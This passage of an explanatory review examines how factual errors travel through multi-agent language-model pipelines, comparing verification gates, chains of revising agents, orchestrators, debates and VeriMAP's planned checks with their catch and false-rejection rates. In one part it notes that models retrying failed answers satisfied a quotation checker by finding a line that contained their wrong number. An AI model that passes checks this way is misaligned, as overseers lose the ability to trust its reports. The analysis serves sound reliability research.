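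Across the ten models, these checks accepted 5,293 correct answers, 944 wrong values and 73 figures the models gave that were not in the pages. About one accepted answer in six was wrong. For the best model it was about one in twenty, and larger models might do better still.

Of the 944 wrong values, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from another column of the right line. In one case, a model was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. It quoted the correct line, which contained four figures, but picked −2,874 instead of 3,145. The answer passed the check because the quotation was genuine and contained the number the model gave.

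These errors differ from the ones Singh and Pawar planted. A number shifted at random by 15% to 40% will seldom equal the correct entry for any neighbouring year, so a gate that looks only for a matching number handles the planted errors well. It can miss a figure from the wrong column, because that figure is always a real one. Nandula's percentages describe errors that passed a particular checker, not the mix of all errors that models make. Still, they make it likely that the 75.4% catch rate of the gate after the researcher overstates what it would catch in deployment.

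Companies tag the figures in their US filings in a machine-readable format called inline XBRL, which records each figure's value, unit, scale and period. These tags are a better reference than the filing's plain text, and Nandula used them as the answer key. A deployed gate could also read them if it can identify which tagged item a sentence is about. Most other kinds of document have no comparable tags.

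The low false positive rate, one mistaken intervention in 266, needs the same caution, because the gates caught exactly 266 planted errors. The count therefore seems to leave out the correct figures in the agents' texts, where false rejections would occur. The analyst writes many correct ratios that appear in no filing, and the paper doesn't report how often the gates flagged them.

### Errors caught but not corrected

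Flagging an error did not always remove it. The gate after the researcher flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of the altered values still appeared in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2% without any gate. Perhaps the analyst sometimes ignored the note or repeated the wrong value next to the right one, but the paper doesn't give the reason.

The later gates mostly flagged the same errors again. The gate after the researcher caught 261 errors on its own, and all three gates together caught 266, so at least 174 of the 179 errors caught after the analyst must have been repeats.

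In 87 of the 266 cases (32.7%), the wrong number disappeared but the right one didn't replace it, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar call this suppression without restoration and attribute it to the next agent's failure to follow the note. To fix this, they propose putting the correct value directly into the agent's input.

A program could go further and overwrite the number before the next agent reads the text, so that the correction doesn't depend on a model following an instruction. But an error in the gate would then silently replace a correct figure with a wrong one. It would be safer to overwrite only where the item, year and unit all match, and to log the old value.

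The pipeline replaced 54.0% of the errors with the right value when it had gates and 26.6% when it had no checks, so the gates account for about half of the corrections. Without checks, the model may have found the unaltered figure elsewhere in the researcher's text or remembered it, since the filings are public.

Singh and Pawar attribute the drop in the quality score, from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with gates, to the gaps. The evaluator scored internal consistency and had no access to the true figures, so it could give full marks to a consistent report based on a false cost. A report lost points when the false cost had been removed and not replaced. They expect that a score that also covered accuracy would favour the gated reports.

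The fall may also be smaller than it looks. The end check changed nothing in the text, so the pipeline with it should have scored about the same as the pipeline without checks, which scored 4.16. Those two scores differ by 0.28 points, while the gated reports scored only 0.23 points below the unchecked ones. Missing figures surely make a report worse, but these scores are too noisy to show by how much.

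### Testing the survival formula

Singh and Pawar also offer a model for predicting how many errors get through pipelines of other lengths. An error moves through four states: a raw fact, a derived figure, part of a narrative and, finally, invisible. They treat this as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current state and not on how the error got there. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of errors that escape the three gates, the share that survives is

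s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106,

or 10.6%. The measured figure was 16.2%. The authors attribute the difference to numbers that the gates failed to match because an agent had rounded them or changed the unit.

A more serious problem with the model is that the product actually estimates how many errors all three gates miss, and it holds only if each gate's misses are independent of the others'. Eighty errors, or 23.1%, escaped every gate, more than twice the estimate. The two later gates together caught 5 of the 85 errors that got past the gate after the researcher. This is as expected, because the same program compares numbers with the same reference all three times, and if it can't match "71200" with "$71.2B" at one handoff, it can't do so at the next.

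The formula also fails in the simplest case, a pipeline with no gates. Every error escapes, so each factor is 1 and the formula predicts 100% survival. The measured figure was 60.7%, because many altered numbers dropped out of the text on their own, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula also underestimates how many errors the gates miss. These two mistakes partly cancel out, which is why 10.6% looks tolerably close to 16.2%.

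A cruder estimate does better. Multiplying the share of errors that survive without gates by the share that every gate misses gives

0.607 × 0.231 = 0.140,

or 14.0%. This isn't a real prediction either, since both numbers come from the same experiment as the result. But it keeps apart two quantities that a developer can measure separately, namely how many errors reach the final text when nobody checks and how many the gates fail to see.

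The difference matters most for long pipelines. For six agents with gates, Singh and Pawar predict that about 8% to 12% of errors survive. More gates of the same kind would hardly reduce the 23.1% of errors that all of them miss. A gate with a different reference or test would be more useful, because it might miss different errors.

### Where to put the gates

Singh and Pawar advise developers to put the first gate directly after the researcher, where numbers still appear in the same form as in the filing. The second priority is a gate after the analyst, and they consider one after the writer not worth adding when resources are limited. For other designs, they suggest checking before an orchestrator or another agent merges parallel outputs, and before an agent writes to a memory that later agents will read.

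The advice to start early is sound for detecting errors. The program found 91.9% of errors in the researcher's text and a smaller share everywhere else, and the gate after the researcher made nearly all of the new catches. But no condition in the experiment used only that gate, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain without the other two gates.

The gated pipeline had 22 points fewer errors than the unchecked one in the analyst's text, and 41 points fewer in the writer's text. The original notes may have taken effect late, or the gate after the analyst may have helped by repeating them. If repetition helped, counting only new catches undervalues the later gates.

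The same applies to the gate after the writer. With gates, the share of errors fell by a third between the writer's text and the final text, from 24.6% to 16.2%, compared with only 8% without them, from 65.9% to 60.7%. This gate took a fraction of a second and made no model call, so dropping it would save little here. If a judge were used instead, the saving could be worthwhile.

Singh and Pawar acknowledge several limits. They tested only finance, where most claims are numerical, although they expect the same effect in medicine and law. Their pipeline had no branches or loops. They planted only large errors, of 5% or more, and expect the gates to catch smaller ones less often. With a 2% tolerance, errors below that size would pass by design.

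### Handing over fields instead of prose

Singh and Pawar tested gates only on free text. They did not compare them with structured handoffs, in which agents pass on typed data fields, citations or values held by a program. That comparison may matter most to anyone building such a pipeline. With a structured handoff in the Boeing case, the researcher would fill in the item, year, value, unit and page. A program would calculate the growth rate, and the writer would insert the value and the growth rate by name without retyping them.

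In such a design, the numbers always stay linked to the filing. A check at the end could compare each figure in the finished report with the filing as easily as a gate can check the figures in the researcher's text, which would remove much of the reason to check numbers at every handoff. The writer's explanation of the rise would still be free text and need its own check. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that structured handoffs might prevent the problem their gates repair, but do not say whether they would work as well or how much flexibility would be lost.

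Fields don't prevent the original misreading, though. If a researcher agent mistakes Boeing's 2021 cost for its 2022 cost, it will enter $59.3 billion in a valid record, and every later step will use that figure. Nandula suggests that a model should also quote the column heading and the stated units, so that a checker can test whether they belong to the figure. Retrying is a poor substitute. Microsoft's Phi-4, one of the ten models, retried 177 answers that had failed a check. Of these, 31 became correct and 16 became wrong answers that passed, because a model can satisfy the checker by finding a line that contains its wrong number.

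## Pipelines in which the next agent is the only check

Gates and typed fields take work to build, and many pipelines have neither. Their developers rely on the next agent to notice mistakes in the text it receives. A capable model could correct a false date or question an odd figure while doing its own job. If it did so reliably, separate gates would add little.

The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline let wrong figures through, but it received only the previous agent's text. An agent that also sees the original question and all the earlier answers has more information to check against.

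### Five hundred chains of revised answers

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tested 500 such chains, 250 with two agents and 250 with three, spread evenly over ten topics such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. The first agent answered a prompt. Each later agent received the prompt and all the earlier answers, and wrote an updated answer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The agents had no documents to consult, so any correction had to come from the models' training, which is easier for a topic like photosynthesis than for a company's costs.

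To score an answer, a program first splits it into single claims. It then scores every claim in two ways, with higher numbers for weaker support. The rule-based score compares the claim with a list of verified facts about the topic. The program turns both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. If s is the claim's similarity to the nearest fact, and ψ its similarity to the nearest known pattern of hallucination, such as an invented person, the score is

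r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. For the other score, a judge reads the claim in context and gives the probabilities that it is correct, an unsupported inference, a fabrication, a contradiction or inconsistent with the context. The program averages each kind of score over all the claims in the answer and combines the two averages:

H = w × (rule-based average) + (1 − w) × (judge's average).

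The weight w rises when the claims lie consistently close to the verified facts.

H does not measure the share of claims that are false, because ψ never falls to zero and even a perfect claim adds to the score. The rule-based part also gives a poor score to any true claim that is missing from the list of facts. It gives a good score to a sentence that dates the fall of the Western Roman Empire to 576, because that sentence closely resembles the same one with the right year, 476. The judge may correct for some of this, but an answer's score can still fall when it stays close to the listed facts without becoming more accurate.

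### A better score and lower accuracy

In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy, which the paper defines as agreement between the claims and the verified facts, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 with three agents and from 0.795 to 0.790 with two.

Accuracy did not rise, although it should have if later agents had only replaced false claims with true ones. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that the agents also dropped valid details and replaced specific statements with safer, less informative ones. Their comparison with other methods supports this conclusion.

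| Method | Hallucination score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.417 | 0.792 |
| One answer after step-by-step reasoning | 0.398 | 0.801 |
| One answer based on retrieved documents | 0.352 | 0.815 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.272 | 0.769 |

The chain has the best hallucination score but the worst accuracy. A single model with documents was more accurate than three models without them.

The study also followed individual false claims from one answer to the next. At the first handoff, the next agent corrected 31.8% of them, weakened 18.5%, left 24.7% as false as before and made 8.9% worse. Most of the rest disappeared. The agent fully corrected about 38% of the false claims that were still recognisable in the next answer, compared with about 47% at the second handoff.

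These figures are the closest the study comes to a catch rate, but they are hard to interpret. The categories add up to 100% and include true claims that an agent turned into false ones, yet none covers true claims that stayed true, which should be the most common kind. The paper doesn't explain which claims it left out.

### Each model kept its place

A bigger problem is that the models seem never to have changed places in these 500 chains. Llama's overall average score is 0.272413, which is also the average for the last answer in the three-agent chains. GPT-5.3's overall average is 0.417564, which is the mean of the first-answer averages in the two-agent chains (0.412643) and the three-agent chains (0.422485).

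Other totals fit as well. If GPT-5.3 opened all 500 chains, DeepSeek came second in all of them, and Llama came third in the 250 longer ones, the models' separate averages combine to an overall score of 0.3609 and a response time of 10.47 seconds, as the paper reports. If the three models had shared the work equally, the overall score would have been 0.346.

So the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 is the difference between a first answer by GPT-5.3 and a revision by Llama. Llama may have corrected errors, or it may just write in a way that scores well. The comparison between chain lengths has the same flaw, because DeepSeek wrote the last answer in the short chains and Llama in the long ones. Significance tests can't separate these explanations, because they only rule out chance.

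The paper's ranking of the models is also flawed. It puts Llama first for reliability and GPT-5.3 last, but Llama always had two earlier answers to work from and GPT-5.3 never had any.

### Runs that changed the order

A further experiment put the three models in all six possible orders.

| Order | Final hallucination score | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek, Llama | 0.263 | 0.772 |
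| DeepSeek, GPT-5.3, Llama | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, Llama, DeepSeek | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| Llama, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek | 0.304 | 0.781 |
| Llama, DeepSeek, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

The last model in a chain affects the result most. Chains that ended with Llama averaged 0.267, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 averaged 0.332. Swapping the two earlier models changed the result by no more than 0.018.

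In these runs, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it answered first and 0.332 when it answered last. The model was the same in both positions, so something about coming last lowered its score by roughly 0.09. That would be more than half of the fall in the main experiment, and the change of model would account for the rest.

But a lower score when GPT-5.3 goes last doesn't prove that it corrected anything. In both of those chains it had access to Llama's answer and could have copied from it. Settling this would require Llama's score when it answers first, which the paper doesn't report. If Llama alone scores about 0.27, a chain that starts with Llama and ends with GPT-5.3 at 0.326 has made the answer worse. Jamshidi and colleagues say that in one order, later rewriting increased hallucination after a reliable start.

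The clearest evidence comes from a comparison in which one model revised its own answer. The score fell from 0.418 to 0.371, and accuracy from 0.792 to 0.781. The paper doesn't name the model, but the starting values match GPT-5.3's first answers. If it is GPT-5.3, revision alone would explain about a third of the fall from 0.418 to 0.272. These figures need some caution, because the paper reports two different scores, 0.333 and 0.352, for the method with retrieved documents.

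The experimental plan also includes chains of five and seven agents, and chains with planted errors, but the paper reports no results for either. The planted errors would have been the most useful test, since they give a catch rate that doesn't depend on the score.

### An orchestrator that reads before it merges

In the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, the jobs of some of the later agents included checking. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested independent agents, whose outputs the system only joins together, and agents under an orchestrator. It also tested two designs with more discussion, one in which agents debate as equals and one that combines an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

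All designs had the same reasoning budget, so checking left less for the work itself. The orchestrated design averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

The paper's factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for the orchestrated design estimate extra work, with a single agent set at 1, though they are easy to misread as error counts. The designs compare differently on success rates.

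| Design | Extra-work factor | Tasks solved | Failures compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator and direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column, calculated from the average success rates, is slightly below the paper's own range of 1.1 to 1.3. By this measure, the orchestrated design failed about as often as a single agent.

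The current version of the paper gives a third measure, the rate of factual errors, which automatic validators counted in each kind of task. The three designs with some form of cross-checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and independent agents made 4.6% more. Cross-checking thus removed about a quarter of the errors that independent agents made:

1 − 0.773 / 1.046 = 0.26.

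The extra-work factors would suggest a cut of three quarters. The two results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things, but a developer deciding whether to add a checking agent should expect a cut closer to one quarter.

Designs that made fewer factual errors did not reliably finish more tasks. The orchestrated design, for example, did poorly on planning tasks. Kim and colleagues found that its orchestrator split a short sequence of moves into unnecessary subtasks, such as looking up a recipe that was instantly available.

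The extra-work factor also had no significant effect on success once the analysis controlled for other differences between the designs. Because the study assigns each design a single value of the factor and includes only five designs, it is hard to separate the factor's effect from that of everything else that differs between them.

### Which errors a reading agent finds

A breakdown by type of error is more informative for someone placing gates.

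| Type of error | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting something already established | 24.1% | 8.3% | 66% |
| Logical contradiction | 16.8% | 9.1% | 46% |
| Numerical error of more than 5% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 21% |
| Misunderstanding between agents | 0% | 1.8% | none |

An agent that reads several outputs side by side can notice when one contradicts another or leaves something out. But it can miss a wrong figure that looks plausible, as in the Boeing example, so a program should check numbers against a reference even when an orchestrator reads every output.

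Adding checking agents can also add errors. In the design that combined an orchestrator with direct messages, misunderstandings between agents rose to 12.4% and numerical errors to 26.4%, above the rate for independent agents.

Kim and colleagues also varied which agents used the stronger model on a web research task. For all three companies' models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers solved 42% of the tasks, while a team of only strong models solved 32%. These results cover one kind of task, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Still, they suggest upgrading the agent that does the work before the agent that reads it.

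### Debates in which agents can correct one another

A debate gives agents more chances to correct errors than a one-way chain, because every agent can return to the question after reading the others' answers. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how such corrections fail. Groups of three, five or seven agents, using open-weight models, first answered a question independently. They then read each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their answers over at most five rounds. The researchers built a taxonomy of what went wrong in 3,211 failed debates.

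Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35% of each. But agents kept a wrong interpretation after being offered a correction in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of the successful ones. They also agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates, compared with 20% of the successful ones.

Part of this difference exists by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct an error. The labelling also differed, because the model that labelled the failures knew they were failures. The paper therefore interprets only the large gaps.

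The figures on what happened to the answer that most agents gave in the first round are more useful for understanding gates, because they yield two rates that resemble a gate's catch rate and false rejection rate.

| Questions | Wrong majorities put right | Right majorities overturned | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 20% | 5% | 37% | 48% |
| HotpotQA (several sources needed) | 42% | 12% | 41% | 61% |
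| MuSiQue (several sources needed) | 21% | 8% | 21% | 36% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 29% | 3% | 54% | 66% |
| Medicine | 61% | 5% | 7% | 63% |
| Ethics | 11% | 17% | 71% | 62% |
| All | 34% | 9% | 39% | 56% |

Debate raised accuracy in five of the six sets, which is easy to miss because the paper emphasizes failures. The medical result probably exaggerates the benefit. The starting accuracy of seven per cent is lower than guessing would achieve on a multiple-choice test, so in many of the starts counted as wrong, the agents presumably gave no answer. On ethics, the agents talked each other out of more right answers than wrong ones.

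When only a minority of agents was right at first, groups of three ended with the right answer about 41% of the time, and groups of seven did so 12% of the time. The agents' stated confidence rose by 10.5 points, to 89%, in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points, to 93%, in those that ended with the right one. Stated confidence therefore gives an agent little help in deciding which other agents to believe.

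Access to retrieved text helped much more than extra agents or assigned roles. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on the two sets of questions that need several sources. Going from three agents to seven had no significant effect on failures, and neither did explicit roles or a supervisor. The models ranged from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, and stronger ones might argue better. But the result agrees with Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, in which documents improved accuracy more than two additional agents did.

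Pitre and colleagues also tried to predict bad agreements one round before they happened. They used a small statistical model that tracked only changes in answers and confidence. For premature consensus, its predictions were correct in 66% of debates, compared with 56% for never warning and 53% for a language model judge that read the whole discussion. The advantage is modest, and the test covered only 304 debates. But a program that watches for sudden agreement needs very little computation, and it could trigger a check of the evidence.

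Agreement among agents that have read each other's answers is weak evidence because the answers are no longer independent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), which compares agent systems with gene networks, describes a wiring pattern in which an action needs a second, independent approval. Its bounds on the errors that get through account for correlation between the mistakes. An agent that starts from the previous agent's draft is hardly independent.

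### When rewriting does more harm than good

A later agent can make a good pipeline worse. At the debates' overall rates, it would correct 33.8% of the wrong outputs it receives and spoil 9.4% of the right ones. If the previous agent is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 outputs the later agent would correct 34 and spoil 85, and the share of right outputs would fall from 90% to about 85%.

In general, if the next agent corrects a share c of wrong outputs and spoils a share f of right ones, it helps only when the earlier step is right less often than

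c / (c + f).

The overall rates give an accuracy limit of 78%. The limit is 92% for the exam questions but only 39% for ethics, well below the 71% that the agents started with, which is why the debates lowered accuracy there. These rates come from groups of mostly small models on hard questions, and a good model would probably change fewer right answers to wrong ones on easier questions, so the limit should be measured for each handoff.

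Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in complete systems. Adding agents tended to worsen results when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The reasons may differ from those in the earlier case, since coordination also used up part of a fixed budget. But the finding implies that relying on other agents helps less as models improve.

A gate with the same two rates would do better than the rewriting agent. Of the 1,000 outputs, it would pass 815 right ones and 66 wrong ones, so 92.5% of what it passed would be right. It would send back the rest, and if the retries were as accurate as the first attempts, that share would stay the same. The gate benefits from the same modest ability to spot errors because it doesn't change the outputs it accepts. When it rejects a right output, the step has to run again, whereas the rewriting agent loses the right answer.

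Developers who have no reference to check against can still use this difference by asking the next agent to list specific objections before it starts its own work, and sending the output back only if there are any. As a judge, the agent still misses the same kinds of errors, but it no longer rewrites text in which it found nothing wrong.

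## Checks written together with the plan

Without tests written in advance, an agent that reads another agent's output has to work out for itself what the output should have been. In VeriMAP, a framework from Purdue University and the research lab Megagon Labs, the agent that plans the work also writes the tests that each step's output must pass, before the work begins. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compare these planned checks with generic judges and with no checks.

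### From a task to a checked plan

The planner, a language model, splits the task into subtasks and arranges them in a graph, with an arrow from each subtask to those that use its result. The graph has no loops, so a program called the coordinator can run each subtask once its inputs are ready. For each subtask, the planner writes an instruction, names the input and output fields, and adds the checks.

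Some checks are Python assertions, lines of code that raise an error when a condition is false. The planner is instructed to write assertions about the output's format, its correctness and edge cases such as an empty list. When code can't check a requirement, the planner writes a criterion in plain language, for example that a summary must mention certain criminal charges. A judge then answers 0 or 1 and gives a reason.

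Another agent, the executor, carries out the subtask. It receives the instruction and the named inputs but never the whole task. In the main experiments the planner was GPT-4.1, and the executor and judge were GPT-4o mini, which cost about a thirteenth as much per word.

An output must pass every check. If it fails one, the executor tries again, with its previous output and the error message or the judge's reason as feedback. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan, using the old plan and a record of the failure, and the run starts again from the first step. After five failed plans, the coordinator stops the run and reports a failure.

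### One subtask with a check of each kind

Suppose the task is to explain how Boeing's costs changed in 2022. A first step finds the costs for both years and the relevant passages in the filing. The planner might then define the second step like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Calculate the percentage rise in costs from 2021 to 2022, and give the reason in one sentence, using only the passages |
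| Inputs | `cost_2021`, `cost_2022`, `passages` |
| Outputs | `rise_pct` (a number), `reason` (a sentence) |
| Python check | `assert abs(outputs["rise_pct"] - 100 * (inputs["cost_2022"] / inputs["cost_2021"] - 1)) < 0.1` |
| Plain-language check | The passages state the reason given in `reason` |

Boeing reported costs of $59.269 billion and $63.106 billion, so the right answer is 6.5%. An executor that returns 8.3% fails the Python check. If it returns 6.5% but attributes the change to supply chains, which the passages don't mention, the judge should answer 0, and the whole output fails even though the number is right.

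The Python check uses the step's inputs as its reference, so it can't detect that an input is wrong. If the first step wrongly gives $71.2 billion for 2022, the check accepts a rise of 20.1%. Only a check that compares the first step's output with the filing can catch that error.

An example from the paper shows what a planned check can add. The problem asks for a value of x that never solves the equation

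(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0,

whatever the value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and the executor gave both as answers. A generic judge accepted them because both do make the denominator zero. But at x = −2 the numerator is zero too, and the equation holds for every a. VeriMAP's planned check put each candidate back into the original equation and rejected −2, and the executor then corrected its answer to 2. The judge was at a disadvantage, however. VeriMAP's plan passed the first step's result on to the last step, while the judge had only the second step's result.

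### Named fields as contracts

When a handoff uses named and typed fields, a program can reject an output that lacks one. Fields also preserve decisions that prose tends to soften. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs in which an earlier agent had correctly found that some condition had to be met before the next action. When the handoff carried this finding directly in the system's state, the finding blocked the action every time. Summaries and plans repeatedly weakened it to a caveat that the next agent could ignore.

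Contracts in existing systems are seldom complete. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. Without access to the code, one set of agents worked out what each call should guarantee. Another set extracted what the code enforced, and human reviewers checked the results. The programs had checks both before and after 82% of the calls, but they failed to meet 63% of the expected conditions, and only 5.3% of the calls satisfied their whole contract. A typed field can still hold a wrong value, so VeriMAP's planner also writes checks on the content.

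### Results on five sets of tasks

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a planned system that had no checks, a planned system that used generic judges, and a single GPT-4.1 agent with the same tools. A generic judge's only criterion is the subtask's own instruction.

| Tasks | Single GPT-4.1 agent | Plan, no checks | Plan, generic judges | Plan, planned checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across news articles) | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
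| HumanEval (short functions) | 90.24% | 78.88% | 88.96% | 93.92% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.49% | 28.38% | 28.38% | 40.54% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

Planned checks scored highest on every dataset, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. On GSM8K, they scored 36.4 points higher than the plan without checks. However, a single agent using GPT-4o mini, the cheap model that VeriMAP uses as its executor, solved 90.0% of these problems. Most of the 36-point gain therefore recovered accuracy that was lost by splitting the task.

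The gains over a single GPT-4.1 agent are mostly small. On Olympiads the difference is 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500, and on BigCodeBench-Hard it is three problems out of 74. The paper reports no significance tests. The gain on MultiHopRAG is larger, at 9.8 points, but using generic judges gave nearly all of it.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checks either. The plan without checks also lacked named fields, so its agents read the raw text of earlier steps. The generic judges were added to that same design. Some of VeriMAP's advantage may therefore come from passing named fields between steps.

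Replanning mattered most on the hard tasks. When Xu and colleagues limited VeriMAP to a single plan, its score fell by more than nine points on each, to 31.08% on BigCodeBench-Hard and 32.0% on Olympiads. With generic judges, replanning added nothing on BigCodeBench-Hard and 5.4 points on Olympiads. The appendix suggests that the single-plan version also had no retries, so these gains may come from retries and new plans combined.

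### Planners that did better with generic judges

The ranking on MultiHopRAG changed when other models did the planning.

| Planner | Single agent | No checks | Generic judges | Planned checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 31.8% | 52.0% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 64.6% |

Planned checks scored 10.0 points lower than generic judges with o3 and 14.4 points lower with Claude Sonnet 4. With Claude, they also scored lower than no checks. Xu and colleagues suggest that planning a task may be harder for a model than solving it directly when the model is already very good at the task. That could apply to Claude but not to o3, which answered fewer than a third of the questions as a single agent. It also doesn't explain why generic judges did better with the same planner.

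A more likely cause is that answers to questions about news contain little that a program can test. With GPT-4.1 as planner, VeriMAP ran 7.36 plain-language checks per MultiHopRAG task and only 0.25 Python checks, so the small judge model gave nearly every verdict. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how often the checks were wrong with the other two planners.

On the other four sets, planned checks beat generic judges with both planners. The largest gain over a single agent claimed for Olympiads in the paper's introduction is 9.8 points, based on o3 scoring 58.6% alone and VeriMAP scoring 68.4% with o3 as its planner. The paper also cites a 34.2-point gain over a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent, but VeriMAP used o3 as its planner in that comparison. With Claude as planner, the gain is 13.5 points.

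In the version published at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add results for the open model gpt-oss-120b. With that model, VeriMAP beat the single agent on four of the five datasets, with leads of 11.8 points on MultiHopRAG and 4.4 on Olympiads. According to the paper, the planner never had access to the benchmarks' own tests, so it wrote its checks on programs itself.

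### Wrong verdicts and their cost

Xu and colleagues also counted wrong verdicts.

| Tasks | Wrong but passed: generic judges | Wrong but passed: planned checks | Right but rejected: generic judges | Right but rejected: planned checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 18.8% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval | 13.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 18.6% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 71.6% | 23.0% | 0% | 21.6% |
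| GSM8K | 12.8% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Olympiads | 65.4% | 55.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

These percentages appear to be shares of all tasks, not catch rates or false rejection rates. VeriMAP got 6.4% of the GSM8K problems wrong, the same share the table lists as wrong but passed. So every wrong answer it gave there had passed its checks, as had about 94% of its wrong answers on Olympiads. This is partly because the system keeps trying until something passes, so the wrong answers left at the end are mostly ones the checks missed. The table leaves out errors that a check caught and a retry fixed.

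BigCodeBench-Hard has the most revealing figures. The generic judges passed all 53 wrong programs, which explains why adding them left accuracy at 28.38%. The planned checks passed only 17 of 44 wrong programs, but they also rejected 16 of the 30 correct ones. The benchmark still counts those 16 as solved, whereas a deployed pipeline would have reported a failure. If the table describes final outputs, 31 programs passed the planned checks and 14 of them were correct. That is 45%, compared with 28% for the generic judges, but the price was more than half of the correct work. (The HumanEval figures for generic judges don't fit the accuracy table, so that row may describe different runs.)

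Xu and colleagues found that the design cost only around $0.001 more per task than a single agent, at 2025 prices. The planner cost more than in the other designs because it had to write the checks, but checking cost less on programming tasks because a Python assertion needs no model call. Hard tasks took more rounds than under generic judges, with an average of 1.85 plans on BigCodeBench-Hard compared with 1.07.

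### When every check has to pass

The all-must-pass rule makes false rejections add up. If seven checks each reject 5% of correct outputs, independently of one another, the share of correct outputs that pass all seven is

0.95⁷ = 0.70,

so the gate rejects about 30% of them. To keep the total at 5%, each check could reject no more than 0.7%.

Under the same rule, if each of the seven checks catches only 30% of wrong outputs, again independently, together they catch 92%. A softer rule could reject an output only when at least two checks fail. False rejections would drop to about 4%, but the catch rate would drop to 67%. Xu and colleagues leave such rules to future work. It would make sense to keep format checks mandatory, because the next step can't use a malformed output, and to apply the softer rule to judges' opinions.

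A Python assertion with a wrong condition rejects the same correct answer every time. Retries would resolve most false rejections if they were random, because fewer than 3% of correct outputs would fail three times in a row.

Recent evidence suggests that rejecting valid solutions is the more common problem. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to check agents' solutions to 222 tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions already known to be valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score, but its programs still rejected about a third of the valid solutions.

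In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. One such program had to identify the office items in a retail order, but its keyword list left out headphones, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. Three retries can't get past a check like that, but a new plan can because it comes with new checks. This may be part of why replanning helped VeriMAP so much.

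The tasks in VerifierBench are harder to check than most VeriMAP subtasks. A program that checks a whole task has to accept every valid way of doing it, including ways its author didn't think of. VeriMAP's planner can narrow the possibilities by fixing each output's name and type in advance.

### A misread task and its matching check

The planner writes both the instruction and the check, so a single misunderstanding can make both wrong. Suppose it tells the executor to calculate the percentage rise in Boeing's cost by dividing the difference by the later year's cost instead of the earlier year's, and its assertion repeats the formula. The check then passes an executor that follows the instruction and returns 6.1%, but rejects the correct answer of 6.5%, so for this kind of error it is worse than having no check.

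Even when a model writes the check separately, the check can contain the same mistake as the work it tests. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which a program and an independently generated condition on its result shared a mistake, so the wrong program passed. Correlated errors of this kind also weaken judges.

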